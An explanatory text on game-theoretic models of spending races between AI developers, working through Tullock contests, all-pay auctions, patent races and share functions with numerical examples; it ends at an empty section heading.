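# Equilibrium spending in races between competing AI developers

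## What an equilibrium of a spending race is

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, as Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Some of that money serves ordinary cloud customers, and some goes into a race in which several companies are trying to build the most capable AI systems and expect large rewards for whoever gets there first. Economists study races like this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. They treat each AI developer as a player and write down what each stands to gain at every level of spending. They then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of spending levels, one for each developer, where no developer would gain by changing only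 its own.

A firm that buys a machine to cut its own costs can work out alone whether the machine is worth the price. A developer in a race is buying a better chance of winning, and how much chance a given sum buys depends on how much its rivals have spent. The heads of two leading developers have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. (Remarks on a conference stage cost the speaker nothing, so they are weak evidence of what either company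 would do.)

### The parts of the game

Economists call this kind of game a *contest*. Players spend to raise their chance of a prize, and they lose what they spend whether or not they win. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* lists elections, lawsuits, wars, lobbying, sport and patent races as examples.

The *players* are the developers. The *prize*, V, is what winning the race is worth to a developer in money. *Effective spending*, x, is the amount of the input that counts towards winning, such as compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems). *Outlay* is the money a developer pays for that input, so it equals the unit cost c times x. A developer that buys chips more cheaply than a rival can get more effective spending from the same outlay. If c is 1, outlay equals effective spending, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

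A rule then turns everyone's spending into chances of winning. In a *lottery contest*, a developer's chance equals its share of total effective spending. If it supplies 30 units out of a total of 120, its chance is a quarter, as if it held 30 of the 120 tickets in a raffle. Economists also call this the Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Other rules make a lead count for more or less.

The same fraction can also represent a share of the prize. This is useful for modeling AI races because nobody knows whether one developer will take the whole market or several will divide it. According to *An Introduction to Contests*, players usually behave the same way under either reading. The exceptions are mostly races that unfold over time and in which a player can go bankrupt.

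A developer's *payoff* is its expected gain: the prize times the chance of winning, minus the outlay. With a total of X across all developers,

payoff = V × (x / X) − c × x.

This formula assumes developers are risk-neutral, meaning they value a 50% chance of winning 100 at exactly 50. It also assumes that the prize is fixed, so spending more does not make it bigger, and that all developers choose their spending at the same time. These are simplifications; for example, a company that would go under if it lost the race is not risk-neutral.

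### Two developers and a prize of 100

Suppose that two developers compete for a prize of 100, that the unit cost is 1, and that the rival spends 16. The other developer's options look like this:

| Own spending | Chance of winning | Expected prize money | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 33.3% | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| 16 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 34.0 |
| 24 | 60.0% | 60.0 | 36.0 |
| 32 | 66.7% | 66.7 | 34.7 |
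| 40 | 71.4% | 71.4 | 31.4 |

The best of these amounts, and of all possible amounts, is 24. It is the *best reply* to 16, meaning the spending that maximises one developer's payoff given what the others spend.

A general formula for the best reply takes a few lines. Write x for the developer's own spending and y for its rival's, so that the payoff is Vx/(x + y) − x. One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by y/(x + y)², which is the derivative of x/(x + y). In expected prize money that is worth Vy/(x + y)², and it costs 1. As long as the extra unit brings in more than 1, the developer should go on spending. The extra gain shrinks steadily as x grows, so the payoff peaks at the point where gain and cost are equal:

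Vy / (x + y)² = 1.

Multiplying both sides by (x + y)² and taking square roots gives x + y = √(Vy), and therefore

x = √(Vy) − y.

The best reply is √(Vy) − y, where V is the prize and y is the rival's spending. For y = 16 that is √1600 − 16 = 24, as in the table. With a unit cost of c instead of 1, the best reply is √(Vy/c) − y. If the rival spends at least as much as the prize is worth, the formula gives zero or less, and the best reply is to stay out. When there are several rivals, y is their combined spending. How they split it does not matter to the developer, because its payoff depends only on its own spending and everyone's total spending. Economists call a game with this property an aggregative game.

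The best reply rises and then falls as the rival spends more, peaking when the rival's spending is a quarter of the prize. It is 9 against a rival who spends 1, 25 against 25, 16 against 64, and 0 against 100. A modest sum already makes winning likely when the rival spends very little, so more money would add hardly anything. When the rival spends a great deal, each extra unit adds little to the developer's share of total spending.

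The rival now faces spending of 24, so its best reply is √2400 − 24, or about 24.99. The first developer's best reply to that is 25, to within rounding. The best reply to 25 is √2500 − 25 = 25, so the replies stop changing.

The starting point of 16 did not affect where they stopped. In an equilibrium each developer's spending has to satisfy the condition above, so Vy/(x + y)² = 1 for one of them and Vx/(x + y)² = 1 for the other. Both can hold only if x = y. Substituting x for y gives V/(4x) = 1, so x = V/4 = 25. Each developer then has a one-half chance of winning and an expected payoff of 50 − 25 = 25.

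It is not an equilibrium for both developers to spend nothing. The lottery rule doesn't define their chances in that case, so Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, gives each player an equal chance. Each developer would then expect 50 at no cost, but either could take the whole prize by spending a single cent. Corchón also proves that a contest among any number of players with the same prize and the same costs has exactly one equilibrium, provided that extra spending does not become more productive as it grows. All players spend the same amount in that equilibrium, which under the lottery rule is (n − 1)V/(n²c), where n is the number of players. Two players spend 25 each, and three spend about 22.2 each, or 66.7 in total.

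### How to read the answer

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of spending levels at which each developer's choice is a best reply to the others'. John Nash defined this kind of equilibrium in 1950, generalising an idea that Augustin Cournot had published in 1838. Spending levels of 25 and 25 are an equilibrium because neither developer gains by changing its own spending while the other's stays the same. Against a rival spending 25, a developer expects 24.4 if it cuts its spending to 20 and 24.5 if it raises it to 30, both less than the 25 it expects if it also spends 25.

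An equilibrium need not be good, even for the players. If both developers spent 5, each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect a payoff of 50 − 5 = 45 instead of 25. But each would gain by spending more, since the best reply to 5 is √500 − 5, about 17.4. A developer that moves to 17.4 expects 60.3, while its rival's payoff drops from 45 to 17.4. The rival then gains by raising its own spending, and two or three more replies bring both back to about 25. A promise to stay at 5 needs someone to enforce it, which is the difficulty Amodei raised.

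His difficulty may still differ from the one in the lottery contest, where a developer would break the pact even if it were certain that its rival would keep it. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. When the risk is small relative to the profit from continuing, each firm continues whatever the other does, much as in the lottery contest. When the risk is large, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. A pact between firms facing a large risk would need less policing, because neither wants to continue if the other has stopped, but each still has to be confident that the other has stopped.

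An equilibrium can be worse for firms than merely forgoing some profit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

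Developers can reach an equilibrium without solving an equation. The two above reached 25 by responding to each other's last move, and each needed to know only its rival's current spending and its own prospects. Real companies have some of this information. The big four publish spending plans and revise them during the year, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the revisions. Not every revision is a response to a rival, however. Microsoft's latest cut, of $5 billion, came from outside suppliers delivering capacity late. Competitors may also fail to reach the equilibrium. In laboratory contests with real money at stake, subjects commonly spend more than the Nash amount, so the 25 is better read as a benchmark than as a precise forecast.

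### Why the total matters

The two developers together spend 50, half of what the prize is worth. Much of the interest in race models is in this total, which affects how soon the technology arrives, how much the race wastes and how dangerous it is.

The patent race, an older model of competition in research, links spending to speed. Each firm makes one investment at the start, which sets the constant rate ρ at which it might make the discovery. The chance that the firm has succeeded by time t is then 1 − e^(−ρt). *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) treats this race as strategically equivalent to a Tullock contest when the firms are patient, meaning they hardly mind waiting for the prize. If the rate is proportional to spending, a firm's chance of being first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which equals its share of total spending. The lottery rule therefore follows from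 a simple model of discovery.

The expected wait for the first discovery is 1 divided by the sum of the developers' rates, so it depends only on total spending. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of effective spending adds 0.01 to the yearly rate. Two developers spending 5 each have a combined rate of 0.1 and an expected wait of ten years. If they spend 25 each, the combined rate is 0.5 and the expected wait is two years. A pact to spend 5 each instead of 25 would save them 40 in total but delay the technology by eight years on average, which outsiders might welcome or regret.

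Early work on spending races was concerned with waste. In 1967 Tullock argued that economists understated the harm from monopoly because they ignored what firms spend to become monopolists, on lawsuits, bribes and favourable laws, and that this spending uses up most of the monopoly's profits. Contest theorists measure the loss by *rent dissipation*, total spending as a fraction of the prize. In the lottery contest with n equal players it is (n − 1)/n, which is a half with two developers, two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten. Early writers expected spending to use up the whole prize, but strategic models showed that some of it is left, and the amount depends partly on the order of moves. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that when players spend one after another and see what earlier players spent, five to ten of them are enough to use up nearly the whole prize, whereas it takes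 a very large number of players when they all choose simultaneously.

Spending is pure waste, though, only if it produces nothing besides a winner. Corchón separates contests such as the fight for a monopoly, which a planner concerned with social welfare would stop, from contests such as research and development, which the same planner might subsidise. AI spending pays for data centres and research that have uses beyond winning the race, so the efficient amount is well above zero. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. On conservative assumptions it puts investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, which would mean that a third of the investment is excess. The estimate rises to around three times the efficient level if demand for the product responds less to its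 price, and nobody can yet measure that response well.

Total spending is less closely tied to danger than to cost or the date of discovery. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the same critical market size, so a faster race is not always more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh make the risk depend only on the most advanced firm's progress. Suppose two races each have total spending of 50, one split 25 and 25 and the other 40 and 10. They cost the same, and under the patent-race model they have the same expected date of discovery. If danger grows with what the leader has built, and the leader builds in proportion to what it spends, the race split 40 and 10 is more dangerous.

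## Choosing the rule that turns spending into winning

The lottery rule is one reasonable assumption about how the race works, but there are others. To compare them, suppose three identical developers compete for a prize of 100 with a unit cost of 1. Under the lottery rule, each spends 22.2, as before, and expects to gain 33.3 − 22.2 = 11.1.

### How much a lead counts

In 1980 Tullock proposed a rule with an adjustable parameter, r, for the returns to spending. Developer i's chance of winning is

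xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The lottery contest is the case r = 1. A developer that spends twice as much as a rival is twice as likely as that rival to win if r is 1, four times as likely if r is 2, and about 1.4 times as likely if r is 0.5.

To find the equilibrium, write p for a developer's chance of winning. The derivative of p with respect to its own spending x is (r/x) × p(1 − p). When n identical developers spend the same amount, p is 1/n, so the condition that one more unit brings in exactly what it costs becomes

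V × (r/x) × (n − 1)/n² = 1.

Each developer therefore spends rV(n − 1)/n², and the total is rV(n − 1)/n. With three developers and a prize of 100:

| r | Each spends | Total | Each expects to gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 133.3 | −11.1 |

The last row is not an equilibrium, because a developer that expects to lose 11.1 can do better by spending nothing. Since every developer always has this option, none can have a negative expected payoff in equilibrium, and expected total spending can't exceed the prize. This holds for every rule under which a developer can stay out for free. Tullock had concluded that total spending exceeds the prize whenever r is greater than n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three developers. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* traces his claim to adding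 up the solutions of the players' first-order conditions, which require only that one more unit of spending gains nothing and can hold even when a player expects a loss.

When r is above 1.5, the three developers cannot all spend the same fixed amount in equilibrium, but there can still be an equilibrium in which fewer of them spend. If r is 1.6, two developers can spend 40 each and expect to gain 10 each, while the third stays out because spending any amount would lose it money on average. Raising r from 1.5 to 1.6 thus cuts total spending from 100 to 80, although a lead now counts for more. The model doesn't determine which developer stays out. Equilibria in which developers choose their spending at random also exist, but *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) calls analyzing them in this family of contests notoriously difficult.

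Economists have a better reason than convenience for using Tullock's formula. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests*, credit earlier theorists with proving that it is the only form consistent with three conditions:

- A player's chance rises with its own spending and falls with anyone else's.
- The relative chances of two players do not depend on a third.
- Multiplying everyone's spending by the same factor leaves all the chances unchanged.

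The second and third conditions may not hold for AI. If one developer publishes a model that only some of its rivals can build on, that developer's presence changes the rivals' odds relative to each other. If reaching the goal takes some minimum amount of compute, multiplying everyone's spending by ten could turn a race that nobody would finish into one that somebody wins.

The formula suits a race in which money helps but luck and good ideas also matter, and r is set according to how much they matter. It also suits a market that several developers share. In Fudenberg and Koh's leading example, firms split the profits at each moment by Tullock's rule, so no firm has to win outright.

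### When the highest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, a tiny lead in spending becomes decisive. The contest turns into an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest bidder takes the prize and everyone pays their bid.

No set of fixed spending levels is an equilibrium here. If two developers tie for the lead at 30, either can win outright by spending a cent more. If one leads alone, it can cut its spending to just above the next highest and still win. If the leaders spend 100, they break even at best. Any developer losing money would do better to drop out, and the remaining leaders could then spend less.

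The developers have to randomize their spending instead. In the symmetric equilibrium for three developers, each spends x or less with probability √(x/100). A developer that spends x then beats both rivals with probability √(x/100) × √(x/100) = x/100. With a prize of 100, that chance is worth x, the same as the amount spent. Every amount between 0 and 100 therefore gives an expected payoff of zero, so no developer prefers one amount to another.

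Each developer spends 33.3 on average, so their total averages 100, which equals the prize. The total in a single race can range from nearly 0 to nearly 300. Half the time a developer spends less than 25, and one time in ten it spends more than 81. The winner spends 60 on average, and the losers together spend an average of 40. The randomness is easier to read as rivals' uncertainty about what a company's board will approve, since the board presumably does not set its budget at random.

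Total spending can equal the value of the prize on average even when no player randomises. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies players who pay for one attempt after another, each producing a result of random quality, until they have a result they are willing to keep. The player with the best result wins. If the number of attempts is unlimited, each player accepts only results in the top nc/V of the range, where n is the number of players, c is the cost of an attempt and V is the value of the prize. With three developers, a prize of 100 and training runs that cost 1 each, that is the top 3%. Each developer then expects to need about 33 runs, so total spending is again 100 on average. When the number of attempts is limited, the players keep some of the prize. The paper mentions AI laboratories tuning their models as a similar case, but the similarity is loose because a laboratory's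 earnings depend on how good its model is, and more than one laboratory can profit.

The all-pay rule fits AI best when more compute reliably produces a better model and all customers move to the best one. If either condition fails, the rule probably overstates spending.

### When winning later is worth less

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models timing, which Tullock's rule and the all-pay auction leave out. In its patent race, each firm again makes a single investment at the start, which sets its success rate, but a prize that arrives later is worth less today.

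Suppose each unit of spending adds λ to a developer's yearly success rate, and let δ be the yearly discount rate, the rate at which a delayed prize loses value. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−λXt), where X is total spending. A developer spending x wins in the next short interval dt with probability λx × e^(−λXt) dt, and a prize won then is worth V × e^(−δt) today. Adding this up over all future dates gives Vλx/(λX + δ). After dividing top and bottom by λ and subtracting the developer's outlay, the payoff is

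Vx/(a + X) − x, where a = δ/λ.

The quantity *a* is the amount of spending at which the success rate equals the discount rate. If each unit of spending adds 0.01 a year to the success rate and the discount rate is 10% a year, *a* is 10. The race is then like a raffle with 10 extra tickets that nobody owns, which represent the value lost to waiting. If developers don't mind waiting, *a* is 0 and the payoff is Vx/X − x, as in a lottery contest.

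With a = 10, the condition for the best spending level is V(a + X − x)/(a + X)² = 1. Three identical developers each supply a third of the total, so x = X/3 and

100 × (10 + 2X/3) = (10 + X)².

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives X² − 46.7X − 900 = 0, whose positive solution is X = 61.3. Each developer spends 20.4 and expects to gain 8.2. Total spending is 5.3 lower than in the lottery contest because part of the prize's value is lost to waiting. Rent dissipation falls from 67% to 61% of the prize's full value, but the prize is worth only 86 on average by the time somebody wins it, and spending is 71% of that. Anyone comparing races needs to state which of the two values they use.

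Loury also found that when more firms join, each spends less but the discovery comes sooner. In the example, as the number of developers rises from two to three to four, each one's spending falls from 24.3 to 20.4 to 17.0, and the expected wait falls from 2.1 years to 1.6 to 1.5. This result applies only when there are already at least two firms. A lone developer would spend 21.6 just to get the prize sooner, and a first rival would push that up to 24.3.

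A single owner of all three developers would also spend 21.6 in total, since with linear chances it makes no difference which of them holds the money. When the developers compete, they spend almost three times as much. Loury found two general sources of excess spending: each firm invests more than would be best for the industry, and too many firms enter.

Some races also have a date after which winning is worth nothing, perhaps because investors lose patience. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) treats a patent race with a deadline as a contest in which an entry must reach a minimum standard. A developer's chance of winning is then its share of total spending times the chance that anybody finishes before the deadline. With no discounting and the same 0.01 per unit of spending, a two-year deadline lowers the three developers' total from 66.7 to about 58, and in 31% of races nobody wins. A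 five-year deadline raises the total to about 68, because the developers also spend to finish in time and five years is long enough for the extra spending to be worth it.

### When costs stop as soon as somebody wins

In Loury's model, firms pay the full cost at the start. Lee and Wilde's reformulation, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), has them pay continuously until the race ends. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) restates this model with two players. Each succeeds at a random time, with a mean of 1 divided by her effort rate, and pays for her effort until one of them succeeds.

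This version needs costs that rise faster than the success rate. If a developer could double its rate by doubling its yearly spending, and the prize were worth racing for, it would always gain by going faster, and no finite level of spending would be an equilibrium. So suppose that a success rate of h per year costs 100h². Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 then raises the cost from 25 to 100. With the same prize of 100 and 10% discount rate, the race can be solved first with each developer paying 100h² once, and then with each paying 100h² every year until somebody wins.

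| Developers | Paying once: each pays | Paying as they go: each pays per year | Paying as they go: expected length of race | Paying as they go: each one's expected total bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 1.39 years | 18.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 0.82 years | 13.6 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 18.7 | 0.58 years | 10.8 |

An extra rival lowers each developer's spending when developers pay at the start, but raises each developer's yearly spending when they pay gradually, which reverses Loury's result. The two versions differ only in the timing of payment.

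A developer that pays everything up front can't recover the money, and another rival makes that spending less likely to win the prize. A developer that pays as it goes weighs, at each moment, the cost of a slightly higher success rate against what success now would bring. Success brings the prize V but ends the race, so the developer gives up v, the value of still being in it. It raises its success rate h until the marginal cost, 200h, equals V − v. Because v is 28.1 with two developers and 13.4 with four, a developer in the more crowded race gives up less by winning now and chooses a higher success rate.

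As rivals join, each developer spends more per year, but its expected total spending falls because the race ends so much sooner, as the last column of the table shows. Comparing annual budgets could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing the full cost of the race, even in the same model.

The reversal also depends on losers getting nothing. In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), costs stop when somebody succeeds, but the race ends for good at a fixed date. She found that more rivals raise each firm's effort if patents are perfect, but may lower it if imitators also earn something. In Doraszelski's *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2008), a firm works harder when its rival does if the loser's reward is smaller than v, because the rival's success would leave it worse off. Once the reward exceeds v, the firm is better off when somebody else wins, so it slackens when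 its rival works harder.

In his numerical examples, two firms race for a prize of 0.23 with a discount rate of 5%. When the loser gets nothing, each firm chooses an effort of 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for the pair. When the loser can copy the discovery immediately and for free, so that both earn 0.23, each chooses 0.073, below the 0.129 that would be best for the pair. For AI, the right assumption depends on how soon and how cheaply the developer that comes second can reproduce the winner's model. If it can do so within months and for a small fraction of the cost, an economic model in which the loser gets nothing is likely to overstate how hard developers race.

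*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in both versions a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm can ever pull ahead. This seems unrealistic for AI developers, who train new models with the data, code and staff they built up while working on old ones. Models of races with several stages relax this assumption.

### A race measured by the gap to the best rival

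*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) departs further from these rules. It gives each AI developer a payoff equal to its own scientific progress minus that of its best rival. Developers choose how open to make their models, from fully closed to fully open, but do not choose how much to spend. Opening a model brings the developer some progress, through outside contributions and easier recruitment, and also brings progress to every rival.

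A developer gains from opening its models when it benefits more than its best rival does, provided the best rival remains the same. Suppose the leader is at 100, a second developer is at 95 and a third is at 60, and opening adds 5 to whoever does it. If the leader opens and the second developer gains 12 from reading its work, the leader goes from 5 ahead to 2 behind. If the third developer opens instead and the leader gains 1, the gap between them shrinks from 40 to 36. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude more generally that a developer that is far behind has more reason to open its models.

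They describe the setting as winner-takes-all, but the payoff is milder than that, since a developer in last place gains by narrowing a gap it will never close. Suppose we add spending to the model, so that money buys progress, and that nothing spills over to rivals. One more unit of a developer's progress then adds exactly one unit to its payoff, whatever the others have done, so its best spending depends only on its own costs. Developers would care about each other's progress but never respond to each other's budgets. This may not matter for a study of openness, but it makes the payoff a poor starting point for a study of spending.

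### Races with many developers

With many players, spending uses up most of the prize under most of these rules. In the lottery contest, the fraction of the prize spent approaches 1 as n grows. With r = 0.5 it approaches only 0.5, so even a very large number of developers would together keep about half of the prize. In the all-pay auction, two players are enough to use up the whole prize.

Other kinds of competition give similar results. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies candidates who spend money to prove their quality to an observer. When they compete for a fixed number of prizes, waste rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes, and it is total when there are enough similar candidates. In one special case with a single prize, the waste is (n − 1)/n, the same as in the lottery contest. Posner's 1975 argument doesn't depend on a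 particular rule. If total spending were less than the prize, newcomers would expect a profit and enter until that profit was gone.

Treating the players as a continuum, each infinitely small, simplifies contests with many players. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, warn that some recent versions of Tullock's rule for a continuum can produce winning probabilities above 1. Because few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, the formulas for small n are a better guide than those that assume free entry or a very large field.

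### Picking a rule

The choice between the two kinds of patent race should depend on when a developer commits its money. A company that builds its own data centres, or signs chip contracts years ahead, pays most of its costs whether or not it wins, as in Loury's model. One that rents compute by the month can stop paying when the race ends, as in Lee and Wilde's. Developers do some of each, and a model could include both kinds of cost.

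Among the rules that don't model time, the choice depends on how reliably the biggest spender wins. The lottery contest is a sensible starting point because its algebra is simple and a race between patient developers leads to the same formula. Solving the model again with an r of 0.5 and 1.5, and with a positive a, then shows whether the conclusion holds. Values of r between 1 and 2 can take more work. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when many unequal players have returns in that range, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is computationally hard. With a handful of developers, a computer can check the possibilities.

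The choice affects what a model predicts when a fourth developer joins the three:

| Rule | Total with three | Total with four | Each with three | Each with four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery contest | 66.7 | 75.0 | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Tullock's rule, r = 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3, and one stays out |
| All-pay auction (averages) | 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Race paid up front, a = 10 | 61.3 | 68.2 | 20.4 | 17.0 |

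A policy that brings in a new competitor raises total spending in the lottery contest and the up-front race but doesn't change it in the other two. If developers pay as they go, the policy also makes each one spend faster.

The rule also determines whether a developer needs to know how spending is split among its rivals. In the lottery contest, only their total spending matters. With r = 2, however, two rivals who spend 30 and 10 add 30² + 10² = 1,000 to the sum in Tullock's formula, while two who spend 20 each add 20² + 20² = 800. In the all-pay auction, a third developer has to beat 30 against the first pair and 20 against the second.

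## Solving a race between unequal developers

Real developers differ, unlike the identical ones in the examples so far. A company that designs its own chips may pay less for a unit of compute, and a company with more customers waiting may earn more if it wins. Best replies are then awkward to work with because each developer responds to a different total of rival spending. With three developers, A responds to what B and C spend together, B to what A and C spend, and C to what A and B spend. Three equations therefore have to hold at once, and ten developers would need ten.

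The total spending of all developers, X, is the same for each of them. We can therefore work out how much each developer would spend if the total were X, then find the X at which these amounts add up to X. This gives one equation with one unknown, however many developers there are.

### Games with one total

The method works because this spending race is an aggregative game, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and one total across all players. Cournot's model of competing producers is the classic example, since the price each firm gets depends on the industry's total output. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) credits the first systematic study of such games to the German economist Reinhard Selten, who defined the class in a 1970 book on pricing. Selten also defined the function that gives the action a player would choose at each value of the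 total.

In 1980 Dubey, Mas-Colell and Shubik made the one-total property an axiom in their theory of markets. In 1994 Corchón analyzed how equilibria of these games respond to outside changes, but he assumed that each player always does less when the others do more. A lottery contest violates that assumption, because a developer's best reply first rises and then falls as its rivals spend more. Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, found weaker conditions that cover contests too.

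Under Tullock's rule with r = 2, the total that matters is the sum of everyone's squared spending. If each developer chooses y = x² instead of its spending x, its chance of winning is its share of total y, so its payoff depends on the others only through that total. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Disguised Aggregative Games*, show that the same substitution works whenever a player's payoff depends on the others through a sum of separate terms, one for each player. It does not work for the all-pay auction, where the payoff depends on the highest rival bid.

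### The share function

In a lottery contest with a unit cost of c, the earlier condition for a best reply is Vy/(x + y)² = c, where x is the developer's own spending and y is its rivals'. Since x + y is the total X, this becomes

V(X − x)/X² = c.

Dividing both sides by V and multiplying by X gives 1 − x/X = (c/V)X. The ratio c/V is the developer's *cost-prize ratio*, k. It is low for a developer that buys compute cheaply or has a lot to gain, so a low k marks a strong competitor. The developer's share of the total is then

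x/X = 1 − kX,

or zero if 1 − kX is negative. This is its *share function*, which gives the share of a total X that the developer would choose to supply if X were the equilibrium total. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the best reply to a rival spending 16 was 24. The total was 40 and the developer's share was 60%, which is 1 − 0.01 × 40.

The share falls in a straight line from nearly 1, when the total X is tiny, to 0 when X reaches 1/k. Cornes and Hartley call this total the dropout point in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (2001 working paper, published in *Economic Theory* in 2005). When X is more than 1/k, a developer that spends nothing has no reason to start, because its first unit would give it about a 1/X chance of winning, worth V/X, which is less than the unit costs.

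A developer's share of total spending is easier to work with than the amount it spends. As total spending X grows, the amount a developer would spend, X − kX², first rises and then falls, while its share only falls. Dickson (2017), in *Multiple-aggregate games*, gives this as the reason for using share functions in contests.

### Finding the total

Suppose developers A, B, C and D compete for a prize of 100 and pay 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 for a unit of effective spending. Their cost-prize ratios are 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 and 0.018. Each row of the table shows the share each developer would supply at a possible level of total effective spending.

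| Total X | A (0.008) | B (0.010) | C (0.012) | D (0.018) | Sum of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 68% | 60% | 52% | 28% | 208% |
| 50 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 160% |
| 60 | 52% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 120% |
| 66.7 | 47% | 33% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 36% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 60% |

If total spending were 40, the developers would want to supply 208% of it, so 40 can't be the equilibrium. At 80, they would want to supply only 60%. The shares sum to 100% at 66.7, so that is the equilibrium total. A spends 31.1, B spends 22.2, C spends 13.3 and D spends nothing.

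A formula gives the same total directly. If m developers are active, meaning that they spend more than zero, their shares sum to m − X × (sum of their k's). Setting this equal to 1 gives

X = (m − 1) / (sum of k over the active developers).

The k's of A, B and C sum to 0.030, so X = 2/0.030 = 66.7. The total is the same as for three identical developers with k = 0.010, because X depends only on the sum of the k's as long as the same developers stay active.

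A developer's expected payoff is V times the square of its share. This is V × its share minus its outlay cx, which equals V × kX × its share. A expects 21.8, B expects 11.1 and C expects 4.0. A's chance of winning is a little over twice C's, but its expected payoff is more than five times as large.

The strongest developer buys the most compute and pays the least for each unit, so total outlay is 63.1, less than the total effective spending of 66.7. Cornes and Hartley prove that when m developers with the same prize are active in a lottery contest, their combined outlay can't exceed (m − 1)/m of the prize, and reaches this limit only if they are identical. If the developers differed in their prizes instead, with a unit cost of 1 for everyone and prizes of 125 for A, 100 for B and 83.3 for C, the k's and the effective spending would be the same, but the combined outlay would be 66.7.

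### Finding who is active

The formula gives the correct total only if it includes exactly the developers who are active. With D included, the k's sum to 0.048 and X is 3/0.048 = 62.5. D's share would then be 1 − 0.018 × 62.5 = −12.5%, which is impossible because a developer cannot supply a negative amount.

To avoid this, list the developers from the lowest k upward and add them one at a time, as long as the next one's dropout point is above the total so far:

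1. Start with A and B. Two developers are always active, because a developer with no rival would cut its spending to almost nothing. The total is 1/0.018 = 55.6.
2. C's dropout point is 1/0.012 = 83.3, which is above 55.6, so C joins. The total rises to 66.7.
3. D's dropout point is 1/0.018 = 55.6, which is below 66.7, so D stays out. Any developer with a higher k than D's would stay out too.

Adding a weaker developer in this way never makes a stronger one drop out. The weaker developer joins only if its share is positive at the new total, and every developer with a lower k has a larger share.

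Equivalently, with m developers already active, the next one joins only if its k is less than m/(m − 1) times their average k. A third developer's k must be less than twice the average of the first two, while an eleventh's must be less than 1.11 times the average of the first ten. D stays out because its k is 1.8 times the average of A, B and C, above the limit of 1.5.

A small cost advantage can therefore keep weaker developers out of the race if enough developers have it. Cornes and Hartley show that only developers of the strongest type are active once there are enough of them. In terms of k, the required number is k₂/(k₂ − k₁), where k₁ is the strongest type's ratio and k₂ is the next type's. Five developers with A's ratio of 0.008 would raise total spending to 100, which is B's dropout point. B would stay out, and so would any number of developers like it, although their unit cost is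 only 25% higher. This result depends on the lottery rule, which limits the value of the first unit of spending.

Under Tullock's rule with r below 1, nobody drops out, because the chance of winning rises at an unlimited rate with the first tiny amount of spending. With r = 0.5, D spends about 4 and wins 17% of the time, while A, B and C win 32%, 27% and 24%. Cornes and Hartley doubt that the first unit of effort is ever that productive. They suggest a modified formula that keeps diminishing returns but limits the value of the first unit, so dropout points return. Their objection seems right for AI, since a developer with a few thousand dollars has practically no chance of training a leading model. A modeller who uses r = 0.5 should check whether the conclusions rely on weak developers who would not be in the race.

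### The race paid up front

The same steps solve Loury's patent race, in which delay reduces the value of the prize. There a developer's payoff is Vx/(a + X) − cx, where *a* acts like extra raffle tickets that nobody owns. If Z = a + X, the best spending level is x = Z − kZ². Adding this up over the m active developers and using X = Z − a gives

(sum of k) × Z² − (m − 1)Z − a = 0.

With a = 10 and developers A, B and C, the equation becomes 0.03Z² − 2Z − 10 = 0, so Z is 71.3 and X is 61.3. The total is again the same as for three identical developers. A's chance of being first rises from 47% to 50%, B's stays at a third, and C's falls from 20% to 17%. Delay hurts C most because the unowned tickets lower everyone's dropout point by 10, and C was already the closest to dropping out.

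### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

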